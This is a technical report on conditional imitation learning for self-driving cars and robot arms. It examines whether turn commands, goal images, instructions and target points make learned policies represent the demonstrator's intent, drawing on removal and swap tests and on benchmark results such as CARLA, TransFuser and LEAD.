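# Goal- and command-conditioned imitation learning: does telling the learner the goal make it model intent?

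## What demonstrations leave out, and what a goal or command adds

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to perform a task from recordings of someone who already can. The recordings might show a person driving through a town or steering a robot arm by remote control to put a cup in a drawer. A training program uses them to fit a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. The approach is attractive because nobody has to write down the rules of driving or invent a numerical score for doing it well. One long-standing difficulty is that the recordings include what the demonstrator saw and did but not what they wanted. A driver with different destinations on Monday and Tuesday might see the same view of a junction both days but turn left on Monday and right on Tuesday.

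The usual remedy is to give the policy the missing purpose as an extra input, such as a turn command, an image of the desired result, or a sentence describing the goal. A good score on the task does not show whether the policy has learned to represent the demonstrator's aim or uses the extra input in some simpler way.

### Behaviour cloning and the fork

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as plain supervised learning. The data are pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ), each an observation and the action the demonstrator took on seeing it. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a function F, nowadays a neural network, so as to

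minimise Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures the gap between the predicted and the recorded action. The squared difference is a common choice. Nothing in the sum refers to why the demonstrator acted.

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) state the assumption behind this formula, which is that some function E satisfies aᵢ = E(oᵢ), so the observation alone determines the action. This is nearly true for lane keeping, since everybody steers left when the road bends left. It is false at a fork, and more data won't help, because drivers who see the same road can turn either way.

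Let steering run from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and suppose that half the demonstrators who reach a certain fork steer −1 and half steer +1. A policy that outputs x there has an average squared error of

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

which is lowest at x = 0. The error there is 1, while either of the actions that people really took would cost 2. So the best policy by the training objective drives straight at the divider, which no demonstrator did. Uneven traffic doesn't rescue it. If 70% of drivers go right, the optimum moves to 0.4, which is still neither road.

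The trouble is as old as neural-network driving. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1988), described a small network that steered a modified van along a wooded path at Carnegie Mellon University. At a fork the network could output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering then often oscillated between them. It did not average, and the reason lies in the design of its output: 45 units each stood for one curvature, and the van followed whichever was most active, so two peaks could exist side by side. (The training images were also computer-generated roads, with the correct curvature supplied by the generator. ALVINN is thus a cousin of behaviour cloning from human drivers more than an instance of it.)

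Averaging happens on real robots. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave a surgical robot demonstrations of two different ways to grasp tissue. A policy that predicts a single action by regression averaged the two and succeeded 0% of the time. Changing how the policy produces its output can fix this. If it samples from the distribution of demonstrated actions, it commits to one of them. That is enough for this task because either grasp works. One of their policies learned only one of the grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time.

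Treating the choice of turn as random isn't enough for a self-driving car, because it reproduces the spread of behaviour in the demonstrations but leaves out its cause, the driver's destination. Codevilla and colleagues remark that a policy that had learned to turn cleanly but had no access to the destination would wander the streets and choose arbitrarily at each intersection.

Forks of this kind are also rarer in the standard datasets than one might expect. Datres and colleagues estimated the average uncertainty about which of several distinct courses of action comes next from a given state, where an even two-way choice counts as one bit. None of the five simulated robot datasets they examined exceeded 0.15 bits, while the tissue data reached 0.76. Plain regression was competitive on the five simulated datasets.

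### Adding the purpose as an input

Codevilla and colleagues write h for the demonstrator's internal state, which can include intentions, goals and prior knowledge. The action is then aᵢ = E(oᵢ, hᵢ), and it is clear what plain behaviour cloning lacks: the policy has to predict the output of E from only one of its two arguments. Their proposal is to supply an extra input c = c(h) that reveals a useful part of h. The data become triples, and training has to

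minimise Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

At the fork, if c is "left" for everyone who steered −1 and "right" for everyone who steered +1, F can output the correct number in both cases, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0. The input doesn't have to reveal all of h. At a junction, a driver only needs to know which way the car ahead will turn, and can see that from its turn signal without knowing where the car is going or whether its driver is late.

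In this report, a "condition" is any such input. Conditions include commands, goals and instructions. A command is chosen from a short fixed list and can be given with a button on the steering wheel; "turn left at the next intersection" is an example. A goal specifies a state to reach, as coordinates, an image or a vector of numbers. An instruction is a sentence in ordinary language. Many of the robot policies that accept instructions are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which developers build by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to produce movements.

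The last kind is the relabelled goal. Hindsight relabelling takes a state or event that a recorded trajectory reached and treats it as the goal of that trajectory. Each recording can supply many goals this way, and nobody has to ask the demonstrator for them. But relabelling replaces the demonstrator's intent, meaning what they were trying to bring about, with the outcome. If a driver means to turn left, finds no gap in the traffic and carries on, relabelling makes the recording an example of how to go straight.

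Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) did something close to this in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*. Their drivers spent about 30 hours on the streets of a European city, choosing routes at random, and the researchers added the turn commands afterwards from the road each driver had taken. Intent and outcome presumably rarely differ for turns at junctions, but they do when a robot arm knocks over a cup on its way to the sponge.

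### What using the condition is worth in training

Giving a policy an input doesn't oblige it to use that input. How strongly the training objective rewards doing so depends on the data, and a little probability shows how. The joint probability of an action and a condition in a given scene factors in two ways:

p(a, c | o) = p(c | o) · p(a | o, c) = p(a | o) · p(c | o, a)

Dividing by p(c | o) gives

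p(a | o, c) = p(a | o) · p(c | o, a) / p(c | o)

The first term on the right is the probability that demonstrators take the action in this scene, whatever their purpose. The fraction adjusts it for the condition. At the even fork, for the action "steer left" and the command "left", the product is ½ × (1/½) = 1, so the command raises the probability of steering left from ½ to 1. At a junction where every recorded driver had the command "left", p(c | o) is 1 and p(c | o, a) is also 1 for any action on record there. The fraction is then 1, and the policy is the same with or without the command.

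*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to explain why robots neglect their instructions. Operators tend to record one task many times in one fixed scene, so seeing a cabinet is almost enough to predict the instruction "open the cabinet".

Averaging over the whole dataset turns the correction into a quantity called conditional mutual information, which one can write in two ways:

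I(a; c | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, c) = H(c | o) − H(c | o, a) ≤ H(c | o)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action, the first difference is the amount by which the condition lowers the best attainable loss. The second difference cannot exceed H(c | o), because the entropy of a condition with countable values is never negative. Using the condition can therefore lower the training loss by no more than the uncertainty about the condition that remains after seeing the scene. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result as a gap between two policies. If H(c | o) is at most ε, the best policy that sees only the scene comes within ε of the best policy that sees both the scene and the condition.

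The result does not apply unchanged to squared error. For goal images, the bound rules out almost nothing, because so many different images could follow from one scene that H(c | o) is large.

Turn commands can add little information on average. Suppose that 5% of the frames in a driving dataset show a junction, where left, straight and right are equally likely commands, and that the image fully determines the command in every other frame. The uncertainty about the command is then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in a junction frame and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.05 × 1.58 ≈ 0.08 bits per frame. A policy that ignored every command would lose at most that much information per frame.

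Real driving data is lopsided, though the 5% figure is invented. Hawke and colleagues found that most of their data showed near-straight driving in the middle of a lane, and resampled it to even out steering and speed. Codevilla and colleagues filled each training batch with equal numbers of examples of each command. With four commands, one of them "follow the road", three quarters of each batch would come from junctions, and the bound would rise to about 1.2 bits on the same assumptions.

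When the scene nearly determines the instruction, the bound is small and a model has little incentive to use the instruction, but it may still be able to learn to do so. The inequality does not prove the stronger claim by Lian and colleagues that the vanishing information prevents a model from learning any dependence of actions on instructions beyond what the scene already captures.

The 0.08 bits in the driving example is an average over mostly uninformative frames. On a junction frame, the incentive to use the command is large, because a policy that ignores it can give the driver's actual choice a probability of only about one third, while a policy that uses it could approach certainty. Even if H(c | o) were zero, functions that use c and functions that don't could achieve the same loss, and which kind the network learned would depend on its design, initialization and earlier training.

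Xu and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that gradient descent from a random start is biased towards the scene-only policy because that policy is simpler. This is plausible, but their derivation covers only the final values of the losses, not how training reaches them.

Conversely, if every recording of "pick up the bowl" has the bowl in one place, the words predict the movement and the camera image adds almost nothing. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) traces a set of robot failures to data like this, in which the same instruction rarely appears with scenes that require different actions. A policy can fit such data by using the instruction alone to choose its movements.

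### Four things a policy can do with a condition

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the training actions well but lacks the structure the designer wanted and fails when circumstances change. The algebra above suggests two shortcuts, one that ignores the condition and one that ignores the scene. For example, a robot might learn from recordings in which the mug always stood on the left of the table, then be asked for the mug when it is on the right and a bowl is on the left.

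If the policy ignores the goal or command, the arm moves where it moved in demonstrations of similar scenes, even when someone requests the bowl.

If the policy uses the condition as a label, the word "mug" triggers the familiar reach to the left, where mugs used to be, and the arm ends up at the bowl. The request does change the behaviour, but by selecting a stored movement.

When the condition contains coordinates, the policy can use them as a geometric cue, heading for the given point with too little regard for what lies between. Codevilla and colleagues saw this in a comparison system that received an arrow towards its destination instead of turn commands. The system eventually veered off the road in the direction of the arrow.

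If the policy treats the condition as the demonstrator's intent, the arm goes to the mug. This requires what one might call intent-level structure, a learned representation of the demonstrator's aim that still produces appropriate actions when the scene or the condition is new. A policy can have more or less of this structure. Behavioural tests can't observe it directly, but they can rule out simpler explanations one at a time.

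*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) left a simulated scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) still went to the location for the scene's original task, so the instruction hardly affected them. Models in the π family went to where the requested object had been during training. A policy that followed the request as intended would have gone to the object's current location. A success rate would have counted both groups as failing, even though the instruction did change where the π models went.

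### Removing a condition and swapping it

The most common way to check whether a condition matters is to remove it, which can be done in two ways. One is to train a second policy that never receives the condition. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out a flaw in this approach for language models. The second model is a different model, so its score shows whether the remaining input is enough to predict the answer, but not what the original model does with the full input. The other way is to blank the condition in the trained policy. But a blank may be unlike anything in training, so one can't tell whether the resulting behaviour reflects how the policy uses the condition or how it reacts to unfamiliar input.

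A removal test can show that a model scores about as well on a given test without a condition. In an early example, Pomerleau gave ALVINN, which took both video and laser range data as input, a constant, obstacle-free range image in place of the real one, and its driving did not get noticeably worse. Yet the trained network's weights showed that the range data contributed to its choice of direction, so the network was using an input that it didn't need on the test road.

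Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction experimentally. In their task, natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw both. Many readers would conclude that the full model also relies on the second sentence alone.

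The researchers took 600 examples that a simple model had answered correctly, half of them from a related task, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed while the target sentence stayed the same. The full model mostly used the context. It answered 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples correctly for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% for the eighth, where the right answer changed from "neither" to "implies".

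A swap test keeps the scene fixed, changes only the condition, and checks whether the behaviour changes as asked. Elazar and colleagues ran an automatic version on ten datasets, replacing one part of the input with the matching part of another, randomly chosen example. How much models relied on partial input depended mainly on the data. Higher accuracy did not always come with greater sensitivity to the swapped part. As GPT-3, a language model, received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose and its sensitivity fell.

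Removing part of the input can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show that a model can do badly without part of its input and still be exploiting a trivial pattern visible only in the full input. The equivalent for a robot would be a policy that fails without its instruction but uses the instruction only as a label.

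In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to one robot policy, a VLA named π₀.₅, in 100 simulated scenes that each held a target object and five others. The arm reached the named object in 74% of scenes with the original instruction, and in 72% when the instruction named a different visible object. A random choice among the six would succeed about one time in six. When the instruction was deleted, the arm still reached for some object in every scene, and when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, it did so in 99%. If the researchers had run only the deletion test and checked only whether the arm still reached for something, the instruction would have seemed to have no effect. The swap shows that the instruction determined which object the arm reached for, though it had little effect on whether the arm reached for anything.

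Zhao and colleagues also scored reaching separately from lifting, so a clumsy grip did not count as a misunderstanding of the instruction. Lifting succeeded in only 48% of the scenes under the original instruction.

A robot that responds correctly when the goal or command is swapped in a familiar scene may be treating it as a label, a geometric cue or an intent, since each would change what the robot does. Telling these apart requires a further change, such as moving the target to a new place, putting an obstacle on the direct line, or making a request that never occurred in training. It also requires looking at the training data. The π models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* went to remembered places, while π₀.₅ in the *InstructMove* scenes mostly found the object that the instruction named, probably because those scenes vary in layout and always contain several plausible objects. Neither the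 picture nor a remembered position would have been enough to fit the demonstrations.

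## Turn commands supplied by the driver

Most later work on controlling a learned driving policy with commands starts from a system built by Codevilla and colleagues. A person drove for two hours through Town 1 of CARLA, a simulator of city streets, and gave commands by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. There were four commands: turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection, or continue along the road. The driver pressed a button when the intended action became clear.

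The driver's commands are about as direct a record of intent as a driving dataset can hold, because the person whose actions the network copies also states their purpose. Hawke and colleagues instead inferred the commands afterward from the road the driver took.

A policy trained only on good driving gets no examples of returning from the edge of a lane, so for about 12 minutes of the two hours of driving, the software gradually pushed the steering off course and the driver had to correct it. The training data included the driver's corrections but not the disturbances.

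### An input or a switch

The policy receives a camera image i, the car's speed m and the command c. In the first of two designs, the command is one more input:

F(i, m, c) = A(I(i), M(m), C(c))

I, M and C are separate networks for the three inputs, and A turns their combined outputs into steering and acceleration. In the second design, the command is a switch:

F(i, m, cₖ) = Aₖ(J(i, m))

A shared network J processes the image and the speed, and each command cₖ has its own output network Aₖ, called a branch. The command determines which branch controls the car.

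Codevilla and colleagues built the second design because nothing forces a network of the first kind to use c. As the junction arithmetic showed, using c can reduce the average training error by very little, so a designer might not be able to tell from the training figures that the network ignores it. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error on recorded driving can perform very differently when they control a car.

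With a separate branch for each command, training on a recording of a left turn updates only the left-turn branch and the shared network. The left-turn branch is never trained on right turns, so it can't average the two at a fork.

The test consisted of 50 trips in Town 1 and 50 in Town 2, which the network had never seen. The start and destination were at least 1 km apart, and a route planner issued the commands. A trip succeeded if the car arrived within a time limit. An infraction was a collision or a departure from the lane.

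| Condition | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Km per infraction, Town 1 | Km per infraction, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Vector to the goal | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command as input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Command as switch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

(The running text of the paper gives 24% for the policy without a condition in Town 2.)

The command clearly matters, even in the design that doesn't force the network to use it. The advantage of the switch over the plain input is less certain. The difference is five trips out of 50 in Town 1 and six in Town 2, or about 1.3 standard errors in each town if the trips are independent. Retraining can also change such scores. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found large differences between policies that differed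 only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training examples. The plain-input policy also drove further between infractions in both towns.

The unconditioned policy drove the most cleanly in Town 1. It had no destination to reach, so it could take the easiest way at each intersection.

Much of the success depended on variation in the training data rather than on commands. Without the 12 minutes of disturbed steering, the branched policy's success rate fell from 88% to 56% in Town 1 and from 64% to 22% in Town 2. Without random changes to the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images, the policy completed no trips in Town 2.

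A physical test gives the switch somewhat better support. The researchers fitted a one-fifth-scale truck with cameras and drove it by remote control for two hours in a residential area. They then tested each design three times on a route with 14 intersections. A turn counted as missed only if the truck failed it twice. The branched policy missed no turns, while the plain-input policy missed 11.1%. A person had to intervene an average of 0.67 times per run with branches and 2.33 times without, and the average run took 2:19 minutes with branches and 4:13 without.

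### An accurate arrow and a car off the road

The policy with the goal vector had the same architecture as the plain-input policy but received an arrow to the destination instead of the command. The arrow was always correct, in training and in testing, but the success rate in Town 1 was 24%, compared with 78% with the command. The only other difference the researchers mention is that they balanced training batches by command for the policies that received commands.

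The arrow affected how the network drove. In Town 1, the distance between infractions fell from 5.76 km with no condition to 1.87 km with the arrow. If the network had ignored the arrow, the two distances should have been about the same. The arrow acted as the geometric cue described earlier, so the car steered towards the goal and eventually left the road.

An arrow to the destination doesn't show which streets lead there. Suppose the destination is 300 m ahead and 300 m to the left. At one junction the street on the left leads there, and at another it is a dead end. The arrow is the same at both, and the camera may show no difference either, so the correct turn depends on information the policy doesn't have. The network could in principle have memorised Town 1's layout from the recordings, but not Town 2's.

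This explains wrong turns better than it explains driving off the road. One possible reason a network leaves the road is that drivers with a destination on the left steer left more often than right over a whole trip. The network could reduce its average error by learning that loose association, then apply it between junctions, where there is no road to turn into. The experiments do not test this explanation. Codevilla and colleagues conclude only that a simple feed-forward network does not automatically learn to convert an arrow into a sequence of turns.

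With turn commands, the network doesn't have to make that conversion. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that takes the car's position and destination, searches the street network for a route with the standard A* algorithm, and outputs left, right or straight at each intersection. It doesn't supply a trajectory or any geometry. The planner has already used the map to decide which opening to take, but the policy still has to find that opening, time the turn and stay on the road.

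The 88% therefore measures the planner and the policy together, and the comparison with the arrow partly measures the effect of having a map.

*Intention-Net* (Gao, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) divided the work in a similar way for an indoor robot at about the same time. A planner drew a path on a rough floor plan, and a network steered the robot using a camera image and an "intention" derived from the path. One version of the intention had four values: turn left, turn right, go forward and stop. The other was a picture of the nearby floor plan with the path drawn on it. Both versions completed five simulated tasks without human help.

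Without the intention, the robot completed only one task, in which, according to the researchers, no junction separated the paths to different goals. In the two unfamiliar environments, the robot was slightly faster with the picture than with the four-way command, at 226 against 237 seconds and 531 against 545. The picture's main advantage is that it can express more than the command, whose four values Gao and colleagues call clearly inadequate at an intersection with five or more branches. Later driving systems also used positions again, usually nearby points on a planned route.

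### What a switch guarantees

A switch ensures that the command selects which branch of the network controls the car. The designer must therefore list the commands in advance and decide which situations count as examples of each. At a roundabout with four exits, "left" and "right" don't identify an exit, and adding a command for each exit requires a new branch and enough recordings to train it. A goal image can't select a branch because there are too many possible images for each to have its own.

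*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes branches as the most common way to use navigational commands, but notes that they scale badly as the number of commands grows. As an alternative, it mentions feeding the command into the middle layers of a single network, where the command can affect the decision more directly than it affects the interpretation of the scene.

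Branching also divides the training data. The right-turn branch learns only from right turns, even though the other recordings also show much of what it needs, such as how to stay clear of a kerb. Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024), in *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*, attribute poor driving in unfamiliar towns to this separation. They let the branches exchange features and changed how the network predicts steering, and success in unseen environments rose by an average of 62% relative to the original method. This suggests that the branches can learn more from each other than they do through the shared image network alone.

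### Commands without branches

In *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019) write that a network given the command as a plain input often ignores it, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes. They retrained both designs on the original recordings and tested them without traffic. They also found hand-written rules in the published code that smoothed the turns and kept the car from stopping, and they tested the branches with and without these rules.

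| Model | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Town 1, 10% of commands changed | Town 2, 10% of commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command as input | 56% | 32% | 13% | 7% |
| Branches | 73% | 54% | 16% | 11% |
| Branches with hand-written rules | 84% | 61% | 19% | 10% |
| Latent-variable model | 88% | 71% | 18% | 11% |
| Latent-variable model with command augmentation | not reported | not reported | 83% | 65% |

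The rules made a difference of 11 points in Town 1 and 7 in Town 2, about as much as the original gap between the two designs. The plain input did worse than branches here too, but a policy that ignored its commands would be unlikely to reach 56%. It would reach a distant destination only by luck, as the policy without commands did on 20% of trips in the original experiment. Poor steering could explain many of the failures, since the plain-input car averaged only 0.76 km between infractions in Town 1. The success rate doesn't show whether a trip failed because the car ignored a command or because it executed a turn badly.

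Their own model does without branches. It adds a hidden variable z, a list of 64 numbers that stands for the driver's unrecorded state of mind. Writing x for the image and speed, training maximises

E[log p(a | c, z, x)] + E[log p(c | z, x)] − KL(q(z | a, c, x) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term rewards the model for predicting the action and the second for predicting the command. The third is a penalty that grows with the information z carries beyond what the scene reveals. During training, a helper network q estimates z from the recorded action and command. At test time, the passenger sets c, and the model draws z from p(z | x), which depends on the scene alone.

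The method works only if the direction of the turn is in c and not in z. Otherwise the model could get the direction from z during training, and at test time the car would turn at random regardless of what the passenger asked for.

The formula barely discourages this. At a junction with three equally likely commands, each of which fixes the action, the second term is −log₂ 3 ≈ −1.58 bits and the penalty is zero if z contains nothing about the command. If z contains the whole command, the second term is zero and the penalty is at least 1.58 bits, so the total can at best tie with the first. Using Gaussian distributions for z lowers the second total somewhat, because three distinct Gaussians can't add up to a single one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a separation is hard to achieve in general, and report that standard training was enough here. Their evidence that the command works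 is therefore experimental, as it is for the plain input.

### A left turn where there is no road

Giving a command in the wrong place is a more revealing test of what it means. Wang and colleagues gave the car a turn command on a straight road with nowhere to turn. A human driver told to "turn left at the next intersection" would keep going until there was one. The plain-input policy, both branched versions and the basic latent-variable model all drove off the road. At a T-junction, given only the command to stay in lane, they drove straight into the barrier.

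In the recordings, turn commands occur only near intersections, so "take the road on the left" and "steer left about now" fit the data equally well. The networks learned something close to the second meaning. The branched policy also made turns in a town it had never seen, so it was using the image to find the road, not just replaying a stored movement. It could carry out the command in new places, but only in situations like those in which drivers had given it. It therefore learned some of the intent behind the command, but not that there has to be a road to turn onto, which a person would take for granted.

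When the researchers changed 10% of the commands at random, no model in this group reached its destination on more than 19% of trips. The augmented model reached its destination on 83% of trips in Town 1 and 65% in Town 2. It distinguishes the command issued from the command executed, and its training data include extra copies of the recordings in which only the issued command is changed. For example, a frame of ordinary lane driving is repeated with "left", "right" and "straight" as the issued command, while the executed command remains "stay in lane". A left turn is repeated with "stay in lane" as the issued command and "left" as the executed one.

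The new behaviour is useful and comes directly from these labels. The designers noticed that a turn command doesn't apply on a straight road and added that information to the data. The driver's button presses alone had not conveyed this.

### Missed turns on real streets

Hawke and colleagues showed that a policy without branches can follow commands on public roads. They fed the command (left, right or straight) into several stages of the part of the network that plans the car's movement. They report that repeating the input made the policy more robust. They tested the car in both directions on two routes of about 1 km each that were not in the training data. The policy with a single forward camera completed 74% of 31 left turns and 87% of 31 right turns.

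One systematic failure was that the car tended to drive straight past narrow side roads. The researchers describe this as ignoring the route, but they trace it to the camera's view, which didn't include that part of the scene. Policies that received the same commands but had two additional side cameras mostly stopped doing this. Their overall turn success barely changed, at 70% for left turns and 86% for right turns, so other failures must have taken its place.

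A car that fails to turn when told to may thus have used the command but failed to find the road. Current systems still have trouble with the turn itself. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that six leading driving models passed an average of 36% of turns in photorealistic simulators, and that late commands did not explain the failures.

The three-way command also restricted where Hawke's team could test. They chose routes with grid-like intersections to keep the commands unambiguous, and say they would prefer a richer description of the route.

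### Every command in every scene

Recorded drivers take one road at each junction, so each recording trains a single branch. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) got around this by first training a teacher network that sees a perfect map of the surroundings from above, including the other vehicles. They then used the teacher to train a student network that sees only a camera image. Both networks have four branches, and in every scene the student learns from all four of the teacher's outputs, including what the teacher would do if it had to turn left, turn right or go straight.

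On navigation trips in the unfamiliar town and in new weather, a student trained on only the relevant branch succeeded 16% of the time. Training all four branches in every scene raised this to 96%. When the student also practised in situations its own driving had led to, success reached 100%.

Each scene is now paired with all four commands, so the scene doesn't reveal the driver's command, and the uncertainty about the command is two bits in every frame, the maximum for four commands. The student has to learn how a left turn differs from a right turn in the same place, which the original recordings never showed. But the teacher learned from ordinary recordings, each with one command. When the student is trained on a left turn in the middle of a straight road, the teacher's left branch is extrapolating, and the student learns the command's meaning from that extrapolation.

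The early scores on this benchmark are now outdated. The original branched method succeeded on 44% of the same kind of trip. In a 2019 follow-up, Codevilla's group pointed out that the benchmark mostly tests lane keeping and 90-degree turns, and proposed a harder one with traffic.

Some planners still use the command as a switch. VAD, which many current systems build on, predicts one path for each of three commands and uses the command to select one, as *NudgeVAD* (2026) describes. *Latent-WAM* (2026) also uses the command to select from several candidate paths. Other planners still take the command as an ordinary input. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists UniAD, which converts the command into an internal vector, and TransFuser, which attaches it to the car's own state.

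None of the early scores comes from a swap test, in which the car approaches the same junction once under each possible command. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) has since introduced a dataset of such junctions.

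## Target points on the route: cars that steer at the marker

The arrow that led Codevilla's car off the road pointed at a destination a kilometre or more away. Researchers working with CARLA later went back to coordinates but placed them much closer together. In their tests, a planner marks the route with target points in the centre of the correct lane, and the policy receives the next point's position relative to the car. The points are about 30 m apart on average and at most 50 m. The first point beyond a junction lies on the road the car should take, so the car needs no turn command.

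A target point identifies a road, as the command "turn left" does, but it also gives the middle of the lane at one place along that road, which a driver would normally have to find by looking. This extra information helps explain why the cars that received it got so far and why some of them cut corners.

### Back to the middle of the lane

Several driving systems trained by imitation have completed most of each route, over distances of about 1.5 km, although such systems should do badly on long routes. Each small steering error takes the car to a position slightly unlike those in the recordings, where it is likely to make a larger error. Codevilla and colleagues had countered this by disturbing the steering while they collected data, but these later systems were trained without such disturbances.

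In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) looked for the reason. They trained two versions of TransFuser, a policy that combines camera and laser scanner data to predict where the car should be over the next two seconds. One received turn commands and the other target points. They trained each version three times and tested it on 16 routes in two towns that were not in the training data.

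The car completed 56% of the route on average with turn commands and 84% with target points. With turn commands, it took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 m from its lane 0.86 times per kilometre, which never happened with target points. The driving score, which multiplies completion by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations, rose less, from 32 to 39. Scores for retrained copies of the same version differed by about as much.

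The researchers then forced cars out of their lanes and looked at the paths the policies planned. Policies given target points planned a path straight to the nearest one. Reaching that point removed the car's accumulated error, because the car was back in the middle of the lane and in a situation like those in the recordings. A car given turn commands got stuck on the sidewalk. The demonstrator, a program with access to the simulator's map, had always driven through the target points, so the rule "head for the next point" fits every recording.

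LAV, an older system, fits the same explanation. Its designers found that a second stage that refined the planned path raised completion by 50 points. Jaeger and colleagues note that only this stage received the target point.

Drift may not account for the whole gap between 56% and 84%. The researchers also trained the version with turn commands on views from a second camera, shifted by up to a metre and rotated by up to five degrees, to teach it to return to its lane. Completion was still no better, at 54%. Either this training was too weak, or the car was also missing turns that a target point would have made obvious. The count of route deviations doesn't show which explanation is right.

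(On recorded driving, TransFuser has the opposite problem: random or wrong turn commands barely change its score, as *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports.)

### When the point lies around a corner

Steering straight at the next target point works only if the road runs straight to it. Suppose a car is 20 m before a right-angled left turn, and the next target point is 10 m down the side street. The straight line to the point leaves the lane at an angle of about 27°. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and traffic drives on the right, the middle of the car crosses into the oncoming lane after less than 4 m. On a straight road, with the car a metre off centre and the point 10 m ahead, the same rule produces a gentle correction of about 6°.

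Jaeger and colleagues found such errors in TransFuser and in another leading system, TCP. At night, in a town outside the training data, both systems planned paths that bent towards a distant target point and drove into the opposing lane.

Besides its path, TransFuser outputs a map of the surroundings from above. In these scenes the map was fairly accurate, so the network had detected the road. The researchers suspected that the problem lay in how this information reached the path planner. The network computes a list of features for each cell of an 8 × 8 grid around the car, and TransFuser averaged the 64 lists into one before planning the path. An average can still show that there is a bend nearby, but it makes the bend's location hard to recover. The target point was added after the averaging, so its coordinates stayed exact.

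They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which keeps the 64 cells separate and lets each predicted position draw on the cells relevant to it. Completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. In CARLA these objects stand only outside the lanes, so the car was evidently leaving its lane less often. Adding the shifted camera views reduced these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre, but completion fell to 90%.

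The shifted views improved lane keeping here, although they had not helped the car with turn commands get further. The improved policy, which the researchers developed into TransFuser++, followed the road between target points better but still relied heavily on the points. In a variant built to measure how much weight the decoder gave each part of its input, the target point received 25% of the weight, 16.5 times an equal share.

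### Why a better view of the road was not enough

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) started from TransFuser++, which already had the new decoder but still had two common failures, even in clear weather and light traffic. If the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the model failed to plan a coherent path. If the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply towards it and ignored vehicles and obstacles in between. It did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle.

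The policy used the target point as a geometric cue. A driver who treated the point as a sign of where the route goes would not hit something to reach it.

Nguyen and colleagues trace this to two causes. The first is that one point gives too little information about the manoeuvre. Suppose the point is 40 m ahead in the left lane, with a parked lorry in the right lane and a car approaching from behind on the left. The demonstrator has a detailed route that shows where to change lanes, but the learner has only the point, and steering towards it is a reasonable guess in most recordings. They call this mismatch "intent asymmetry". Their demonstrator is a rule-based program, so "intent" here means its planned route, which is narrower than what a person wants from a trip.

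The second cause is where the target point entered the network. TransFuser++ had kept a small recurrent module from the older design, placed after the decoder. This module turned the decoder's output into a path one position at a time, and its memory started as an encoding of the target point. The decoder had six layers and worked with 256 numbers per item, while the recurrent module had one layer and a memory of 64 numbers. The target point arrived after the network had finished processing the scene, and the small module had little capacity to relate the two. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the module therefore relied on the stronger signal, the target point.

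The module also affected only steering, while a separate output set the speed without using the target point. Steering and speed matched as long as the car was on its route, as it always was in training. Off the route, the car could turn hard towards the point at a speed that didn't suit the turn.

The table shows the driving scores and their spread across three training runs. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km each, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m each.

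| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| Revised demonstrations | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Late module removed | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

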